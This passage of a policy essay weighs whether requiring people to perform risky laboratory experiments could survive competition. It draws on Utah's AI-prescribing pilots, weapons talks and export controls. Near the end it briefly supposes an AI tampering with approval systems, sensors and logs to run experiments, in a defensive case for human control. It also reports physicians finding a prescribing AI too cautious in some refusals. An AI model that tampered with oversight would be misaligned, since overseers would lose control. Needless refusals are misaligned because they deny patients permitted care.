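Nolla Health began treating mild to moderate acne in this way on 5 October 2026. Its patients upload photographs of their faces, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of checks. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician does a daily review afterwards. In the last stage, a physician checks a weekly sample.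 The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes physician review that loosens in stages. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. Review then becomes weekly, and later covers a monthly sample of at least 10%. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it.

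Even a quick check by a physician is expensive for such a cheap service. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports a subscription price of $4.99. At an assumed $150 an hour, that pays for two minutes of a physician's time, or one minute each if two physicians must check. If one physician later checks a tenth of the cases, the same money pays for 20 minutes per case checked. The company could hardly keep its price without loosening the checks, whatever its competitors did.

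An earlier pilot shows that the loosening is not automatic. Doctronic's AI renews physicians' prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that physicians were still checking every case seven months after the partnership began. They had agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, although the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. They thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Utah has since made the next stage harder to reach. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to qualify, and now needs 250 in each group of drugs.

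On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, but the board still can't block a pilot.

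Companies must file monthly reports, which the state audits, and report serious harm within 24 hours. In pilots like Nolla's, physicians take back charge of every prescription after a report of serious harm. Federal enforcement looks weaker. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow an AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive only its own rules.

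Competition between states may also matter. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it picked Utah partly because the state had the "most mature AI sandbox", and that it had talked to regulators in Arizona. A state that required permanent checks might lose such companies to its neighbours. But Utah's officials mostly give other reasons for the pilots, such as long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers.

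Utah's checks are a form of approval that turns into supervision, since the AI does the work and a physician only reviews it. Each check compares the AI's decision with a physician's, so the state can measure how often they differ. This is an advantage over a human-execution rule, under which a technician who carries out an AI's experiment produces a result but no second opinion on whether the experiment was safe.

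The measurements can also miss rare harms, which would be a bigger problem in a laboratory. If 600 patients pass through the first two stages without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm is probably below about 0.5%. But a problem that affects one patient in 10,000 would have a 94% chance of not appearing. That may be acceptable for acne cream, which can do only limited damage. A laboratory that works with dangerous viruses would need evidence about much rarer events, and 600 uneventful experiments with robots would provide very little.

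### Human control of weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Many governments want binding rules to keep people in control of these decisions, but they have not agreed on any. Some countries have their own policies. A US Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each attack.

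A delay of seconds can matter here. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres while its operator takes ten seconds to decide, and if the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can't decide at all. Navies have accepted exceptions where people are too slow. Since the 1980s, some ships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft international rules. They put off deciding whether the rules will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

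All 128 members have to agree, so a large majority was not enough. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers that opposed binding rules. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and its procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. One diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

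A binding rule on such weapons would most benefit civilians and countries that can't afford to compete in building them. The countries best able to build them have the least reason to agree. Drug regulation is almost the reverse, because the richest markets enforce the rule and anyone who wants to sell there has to follow it.

Violations would be hard to detect even if every country signed. Weapons programmes are secret, and a drone may look the same whether a person or its software picks the target. A government could switch between the two with a software update. Laboratories are easier to inspect, because their robots take up space and need supplies, and companies usually want to publish or sell their results. Military laboratories, and those of companies that kept their methods secret, would be harder to inspect than other laboratories.

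Some observers suggest negotiating a treaty outside the UN convention, so that no single country could block it. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. They dropped a safeguard because a rival had never adopted it, and the argument about competition implies that laboratories would do the same.

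### Where competition mattered and where it did not

Russia acted without the safeguard in both the vaccine race and the landmine case, but its rivals responded differently. American and European regulators could let Russia approve a vaccine first without losing much, because their own citizens still wanted proof that a vaccine worked. Russia's neighbours, however, feared an invasion. A company that falls behind in drug discovery might lose a patent or go bankrupt, which is serious but much less so than losing a war. The landmine case is therefore a better guide to military research than to most commercial laboratories.

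Rules that took a lot of time could also last. Drug trials take far longer than any of the other safeguards, yet the requirement has lasted more than 60 years because a company that ignores it can't sell its product. In Utah, each check takes a physician only a few minutes, but the state plans to have only a sample checked once the AI has done well enough.

Rules can also end or loosen for good reasons. Airlines stopped using flight engineers after a review found that two people could handle the cockpit, and NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines after years without the feared accidents. If robots proved as safe as technicians for a certain kind of experiment, dropping the human-execution rule for those experiments would be sensible, even if competitors also pushed for it.

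The cases can't show which condition mattered most, because they differ in several ways at once. The two-pilot rule is easy to check, has strong unions behind it and protects paying customers, and any one of these might be enough to explain why it has lasted. Well-known cases may also give too favourable a picture. If a few companies had adopted a precaution and quietly dropped it within a year, hardly anyone would have written about it.

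| Rule | Cost | Whom it covered | How breaches come to light | Who gained from keeping it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trials before drug approval (US, 1962) | About 7 years per drug, including review | Everyone selling drugs in the US | Companies submit data; inspectors visit trial sites | Patients; companies with effective drugs | In force, with faster routes since 1992 |
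| Recombinant DNA pause (1974–75) and guidelines (1976) | About 7 months for the pause; special laboratories for some later work | Volunteers at first, then institutions with NIH funding | Local committees, colleagues and journalists | The public; scientists who feared stricter laws | Pause ended in 1975; guidelines relaxed from the late 1970s |
| Two pilots in airliners | About $1 per passenger per hour, on assumed wages | Every airline flying the aircraft | Anyone can count the pilots | Passengers and pilots | Kept after the European review of 2021–25 |
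| Limits on port automation (2025) | No separate figure; possibly little time | 24,000 container workers' jobs on the East and Gulf coasts | Workers see the equipment; joint committees | Dockworkers | In force until 30 September 2030 |
| Physician checks on Nolla's AI (Utah, 2026) | Minutes of a physician's time per case | One company's acne patients | Monthly reports, audits and 24-hour incident reports | Patients and physicians | Due to loosen after 100 patients and again after about 500 more |
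| Human control of weapons | Seconds per decision; no attack if the link fails | No binding international rule yet | No agreed method; programmes are secret | Civilians; countries without advanced weapons | Experts to draft rules in 2027–28, binding or not |

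## What would have to be true for the rule to last

Six conditions would help a human-execution rule survive competition:

1. The rule covers all serious competitors. Otherwise those outside it take the lead.
2. Outsiders can tell whether people or robots did the work. Otherwise a laboratory that keeps the rule can't trust its rivals to keep it.
3. The rule adds little time where it applies, so breaking it gains little.
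4. The rule prevents harm that cheaper checks would miss. Otherwise there is no good reason to keep it.
5. Someone with power gains from the rule, such as an insurer, a buyer, a regulator or a union.
6. The leading laboratories are far enough ahead to afford the delay.

The rule doesn't need to meet all six conditions. If governments enforce it, they need the first two, coverage and detection. An enforced rule can slow work a great deal, as drug trials do, because nobody gets ahead by ignoring it. Without enforcement, laboratories have to want to keep the rule, so it must burden them little and benefit them privately. A laboratory then has no reason to drop the rule even if a rival does, and nobody has to inspect it. Protection matters in both cases, because a rule that protects nobody should be dropped. If every other condition is missing, a lead over rivals can still sustain the rule for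 a while.

A cheap rule is also easier to enforce. In the two-firm example, with a drug worth $100 million, a firm gains about $18 million by dropping the rule. A fine deters the firm only if

fine × chance of getting caught > gain from dropping the rule

| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed if the gain is $18 million | Fine needed if the gain is $1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 million | $14 million |
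| 50% | $36 million | $2.8 million |
| 90% | $20 million | $1.6 million |

The last column is for a rule that applies to one experiment in 20, explained later in this section. Few start-ups could pay the fines in the middle column, so a general rule would need either very good detection or a penalty other than money, such as closing the laboratory.

### Covering every serious competitor

King argues that national regulation won't be enough where AI models, cloud laboratories and collaborations cross borders. The main reason to doubt that full coverage is possible is that companies could send their experiments to a single country with good robots and no rule, which could undo a general ban.

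A rule limited to the most dangerous pathogens would need fewer governments to agree, since only a few dozen laboratories in the world have the highest level of containment. A country with a large market could also make foreign companies comply by refusing products made in violation of the rule, as the FDA refuses untested drugs. But the FDA can check trial data, and a regulator couldn't tell by examining a molecule whether a robot or a chemist had made it.

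Two diplomatic efforts on AI safety were under way in early December 2026, and neither deals with who carries out experiments. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
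- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact's core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. An automated laboratory with a human approver and an off switch would satisfy it, so the compact could succeed completely without requiring anyone to do laboratory work by hand. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those could in principle mention laboratories.

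The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it could provide the coverage a rule would need. But agreement looks difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain will seek the international deal before introducing its own AI law, so slow negotiations could delay both.

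The second effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, already has signatures. AI developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate", to support outside evaluation. The text names biological misuse among the dangers but does not mention laboratory robots. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting.

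Stanciuc also reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it has no means of enforcement. No company whose main business is automated laboratories appears on the Dutch government's list. The first condition is therefore far from met, even for commitments much weaker than a human-execution rule.

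### Telling whether a person did the work

An experiment's results rarely show whether a person or a robot did the lab work, so inspectors would have to examine a laboratory's purchases, premises and records, and what its staff report.

Few companies make large automated systems, so their sales are easy to follow, but small robots are harder to track. Chan and colleagues describe a test in which an AI model wrote scripts for a liquid handler made by Opentrons, a company known for low-cost machines, and the robot correctly assembled DNA. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if requests can go to unregulated machines elsewhere. And if the rule covers only risky experiments, a laboratory may legally own robots for other work, so a sale would not prove a violation.

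Orders for reagents and plastic plates show how many experiments a laboratory is running, and DNA orders also show what it is trying to make. A supplier that screens orders could warn inspectors that a risky experiment is coming, but it wouldn't know who would carry it out. Screening also has large gaps. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that US rules do not bind all private suppliers. A customer can also split a dangerous sequence into several innocent-looking orders, or make the DNA on a benchtop machine.

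Inspectors on site could compare a laboratory's output with its staff hours. If a technician needs 100 seconds to prepare a mixture, as in the earlier estimate for Ginkgo's experiment, 50,000 mixtures a month take about 1,390 hours, or nearly nine full-time people. A laboratory that employs two technicians and reports that much output must have used robots. Inspectors would catch a company that had automated everything this way, but they would miss 20 forbidden experiments among thousands of permitted ones.

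To catch those, inspectors would have to arrive at the right time. Suppose a laboratory uses robots for forbidden work on 20 of its 250 working days, and inspectors make four surprise visits a year. Their chance of arriving on at least one of those days is

1 − (230/250)⁴ ≈ 28%

A fine of about $5 million would then be enough for the limited rule, with its gain of $1.4 million. The general rule would need a fine of about $63 million, although it is also much easier to check. Inspectors would need to come at night too, when robots have the greatest advantage. The Chemical Weapons Convention has international inspectors who visit chemical plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none, so someone would have to create an inspectorate for biology from nothing.

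Better records could make visits less important. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that links each action an AI suggests to the safety check it passed, the machine that performed it and the result. The log would also include every human override and connect to the machines' raw signals through hashes, short codes that no longer match if someone alters the data. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a way to line up a robot's code with video of the run and the contents of each well, so a scientist can see what happened.

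These records are good evidence of what a connected robot did, but enforcing a human-execution rule requires evidence that no robot did the work. A dishonest laboratory could use a second robot and keep it off the log. Video of the technicians would be more convincing, although the footage could also help train machines to replace them.

Staff may be the best source of information, because they know who did the work. The Paris Call commits governments to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic AI risks, though not breaches of laboratory rules. Replacing staff with robots leaves fewer people who could report a violation. If each of 20 employees independently had a 5% chance of reporting one in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. In an automated laboratory with five employees, it would be 23%.

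In late 2026, inspectors could probably detect wholesale automation at a laboratory that let them in. They couldn't reliably detect occasional use of robots, and no international body has the authority to look for it.

### Export controls as a precedent

Governments already restrict some laboratory equipment. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) introduced licence requirements for exporting two kinds of advanced measuring instrument. The first was flow cytometers, which measure individual cells, if they had at least 26 detectors or were designed for spectral analysis. The second was a type of mass spectrometer for studying whole proteins. Officials would normally refuse licences for a group of countries that includes China. The bureau expected about 1,170 more licences a year, and exporters had to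 file records of shipments to a wider group of countries.

This shows that a government can define laboratory equipment precisely enough to regulate it, and can track where it goes. Robots would be a natural addition to the list. But the bureau feared that other countries would use the instruments to produce biological data and train AI for military purposes. The controls were meant to slow rivals, and American laboratories could still buy the same instruments. Under a human-execution rule, a country would have to slow its own laboratories as well, which is much harder to accept. An export licence also depends on the buyer's identity and stated plans, and officials may never see how the laboratory uses the machine.

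Cloud laboratories complicate export controls because a foreign customer can use equipment that never leaves the country. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta explain in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025) that the customer's instructions and the resulting data can count as transfers of technology. The Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls against chemical and biological weapons, already has common lists of pathogens, chemicals and equipment. However, an exemption for basic research may cover much of what a cloud laboratory produces, and many new companies know little about the controls.

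These laboratories would still be a practical place to start. They usually ask customers for a name, an affiliation and payment details. There are also few of them, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues. A government could require each one to report which risky experiments it runs and for whom. Brockmann and colleagues warn that a secret weapons programme might order its experiments through a respectable university, so knowing a customer's name is weak protection against a determined state.

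### A rule for risky experiments only

Suppose the rule covers 5% of experiments and robots may carry out the rest. In the 20-day example, a cycle takes 10.1 days with people and 4.7 with robots once an AI does the design. The average cycle then takes

0.05 × 10.1 + 0.95 × 4.7 = 4.97 days

which is about 6% longer than with full automation. A firm that drops the rule gains about 1.4 instead of 18.

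| Share of experiments under the rule | Average cycle | Cost of the rule | Gain from dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.97 days | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 5.8 days | 1.23 | 5 |
| 50% | 7.4 days | 1.57 | 11 |
| 100% | 10.1 days | 2.15 | 18 |

The position paper *Without Safeguards, AI-Biology Integration Risks Creating Future Pandemics* helps identify which experiments belong in the 5%. It warns that AI protein models connected to automated laboratories could efficiently improve a pathogen's ability to escape the immune system or spread, even for users without deep expertise. Robots that test thousands of new coolants pose no comparable danger.

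The 6% figure assumes that the experiments run one after another, or that the risky ones delay nothing else. In a vaccine project, for example, each round might consist of 19 harmless tests and one test with live virus, all run at the same time. The AI needs all 20 results before it can design the next round. Robots finish the 19 tests in 4.7 days, but the person working with the virus doesn't finish until day 10.1. The rule covers only 5% of the experiments but makes every round 2.15 times as long, and the gain from dropping it is back to 18.

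The delay therefore depends on how much of the longest chain of dependent steps falls under the rule. A laboratory can shorten it by putting its best people on the step that everyone is waiting for. Dividing the hands-on work among three technicians would again cut the slowdown to 1.3, and most companies could afford that for one experiment in 20. The AI could also continue with designs that don't depend on the virus result, as software does when it chooses experiments in batches.

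Somebody also has to decide which experiments are dangerous. Suppose a company plans 1,000 experiments, 50 of them dangerous, and a reviewer correctly flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The rule then covers 45 dangerous and about 48 harmless experiments. That raises the slowdown from 6% to about 11%, and robots still carry out the other five dangerous experiments. The company has an incentive to describe its work as harmless, so the reviewer's bonus should not depend on speed.

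Lists of known pathogens and toxins make classification easier, but an AI can design ones that aren't listed. Chan and colleagues recall that researchers told an AI drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours it had produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them new. *Agentic Economies* suggests handling such cases with software that predicts how toxic a product would be and sends the request to a human committee if the prediction is above a threshold. This works only as well as the prediction, and the danger of some experiments becomes clear only after someone has done them.

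For the rule to last, following it must have few drawbacks. A rule limited to risky experiments can meet that condition if other work doesn't have to wait for them. For now, the condition is also met wherever people still do the work better than robots.

### Who would gain from keeping it

A firm will keep even a cheap rule only if it gets something in return. On a $100 million drug, the benefit has to exceed about $1.4 million for the limited rule and $18 million for the general one, plus the extra wages. An insurance discount or a grant condition might be worth $1.4 million, but is very unlikely to be worth $18 million.

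GovAI has proposed ways to create such benefits for biosafety in general, such as having insurers, funders and investors check a laboratory's biosafety standards before they commit money. They could also add a human-execution clause to their contracts. An insurer would want the clause only if it expected fewer or smaller claims as a result, but the clause could instead increase claims, since robots keep staff away from pathogens.

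GovAI also wants laboratories to show a biosafety certificate before they get access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. If the certificate required people to carry out the riskiest experiments, laboratories would have a powerful incentive to comply, because losing it would mean losing the AI that designs their work. A handful of AI developers could apply this condition in many countries without waiting for a treaty. It would not cover AI that nobody controls access to. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Small laboratories and hobbyists, which GovAI worries about because they often work outside normal safety procedures, may also have no insurer or investor to satisfy.

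Workers would gain from the rule directly, but automation reduces their number and therefore their bargaining power. GEN describes a future university laboratory with a principal investigator, some trainees and little of today's hierarchy between them. Companies that sell chemistry done by hand might support the rule more strongly because it would protect them from automated competitors, but their support would last only until they bought robots of their own.

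As of December 2026, no insurer, buyer, regulator or union is known to have demanded a human-execution rule. The Belfer Center warns that AI companies' voluntary safeguards are vulnerable to competitive pressure, and a laboratory's voluntary promise to keep humans doing its experiments would be vulnerable to the same pressure.

### How large a lead would be enough

The rule adds 5.4 days to each cycle in the 20-day example, so a leader with 15 cycles to go would need to be at least 81 days ahead of a rival with robots to finish first. Under the 5% rule, a four-day lead would be enough if the risky experiments don't hold up the rest.

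Leads are hard to measure, because a firm seldom knows how many cycles its rival has left. They also run out. A laboratory that uses up 81 days of its lead on one drug may have no lead left when it starts the next, and its rivals' robots will probably have improved by then. A lead is therefore a poor basis for a permanent rule, though it might protect a temporary one while governments negotiate.

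Public money could let some laboratories keep the rule without having a lead over their competitors. A public virology laboratory, for example, could keep it because its funding doesn't depend on winning a patent. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race to AGI, a government-sponsored project that puts safety first can encourage private firms to be more careful. The model is also a reason for caution about limiting firms' resources to slow them down. When there are few competitors, more resources can make them safer, because they have enough to spend on safety as well as speed.

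Neither PNNL nor the start-ups that build automated laboratories act as if they were far enough ahead to wait.

### Whether cheaper checks would do as well

Even if the other conditions held, the rule should be replaced if robots with different safeguards were just as safe and much faster. The main alternative safeguards are human approval, conditions under which the robots must stop, and physical containment.

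*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a working example of approval. A researcher approves a whole campaign of measurements and switches it on. An AI agent chooses measurements within the approved limits, but it can't change the limits or control the instrument directly. Laboratory software checks and logs every request. In a test that compared oxidants (chemicals that drive a type of reaction), the agent noticed failed sample transfers and found the best oxidant and how much of it to use. An independent analysis of the data gave the same ranking.

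GovAI wants standards for containment in self-driving laboratories, and stop conditions that halt an experiment until someone has reviewed it. *Safe-SDL* (2026) shows what this could involve in biology. Filters and ultraviolet light remove contamination, and differences in air pressure keep air flowing from clean areas towards contaminated ones. If a condition is unsafe, the system suspends all work until someone has dealt with it. Zhang and colleagues' design would also monitor temperature, force and distance throughout a run, including during long waits when nobody is watching.

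These safeguards would delay research far less than human execution would. The table shows the effect of each on the 4.7-day automated cycle, assuming that an approval takes one day and a stop for review takes two.

| Safeguard | Average cycle | Slowdown | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry out every step | 10.1 days | 2.15 | A dangerous purpose that the technician doesn't recognise |
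| A person approves every cycle | 5.7 days | 1.21 | Anything that goes wrong after approval |
| A person approves ten cycles at once | 4.8 days | 1.02 | A dangerous turn within the approved limits |
| Robots stop for review in one cycle out of 20 | 4.8 days | 1.02 | Hazards that no sensor or rule covers |
| Containment | 4.7 days | 1 | Deliberate misuse of the product |

A laboratory could use all the alternatives together and still finish a cycle in about six days or less. Suppose approvers catch 70% of dangerous experiments and stop conditions catch half of the rest. Together they catch 85%, so technicians would have to catch more than that to justify the extra delay. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The two checks may also miss the same dangerous experiments if both rely on the AI's own description of the experiment.

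Human execution does have some advantages. Brockmann and colleagues note that cloud laboratories can't yet replace a person watching in the room, who can check quality more often and find mistakes earlier. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* points out that failures such as contamination and mixed-up samples can ruin a biology experiment without setting off an alarm. Zhang and colleagues accept that biological and chemical hazards outside their system's specification need separate controls and human approval. They have built the control software and basic logging but have not yet validated the safety system on real equipment.

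The most important advantage of requiring a technician may be that an AI that had tampered with the approval system, the sensors and the log would still need someone's hands to run the experiment. A power switch with a physical key, kept off the network, would provide some of the same protection and take only seconds to use. If the worry is that an AI could run too many dangerous experiments before anyone understood the results, a government could limit the number per week without requiring people to do them by hand.

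Human execution also exposes staff to dangerous materials and gives more insiders access to them. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass many safeguards. Cong, the Stanford professor who compares automated laboratories to self-driving cars, cites a crash rate per mile 68% lower for the cars than for human drivers in the same environment. Laboratory robots have no such record yet, so the comparison shows only that machines can become safer than people at a physical task.

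Some dangers would remain under any of these arrangements. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* points out that a physical interlock can't stop an AI from releasing a harmful protocol, and a technician can't either. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* recommends stronger DNA screening and better outbreak surveillance, which would help whether the dangerous work happened in an automated laboratory or at an ordinary bench.

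An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues propose to plant known faults in automated runs and measure how many hazards the system stops, how often it stops harmless work and how quickly it reaches a safe state. Researchers could give technicians and approvers harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments and take the same measurements. GovAI's proposed registry of accidents and near misses would add evidence from ordinary work, especially if each entry recorded whether a person or a robot was handling the material.

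Until such results exist, the case for human execution is strongest where an undetected mistake could start an epidemic. King thinks laboratories should give machines more autonomy only after they have proved reliable with less. On that principle, people would at first carry out the riskiest experiments themselves, then approve robots' work, and later check only a sample of it. For most chemistry and materials science, approval, stop conditions and containment already seem better than requiring people to do the experiments.
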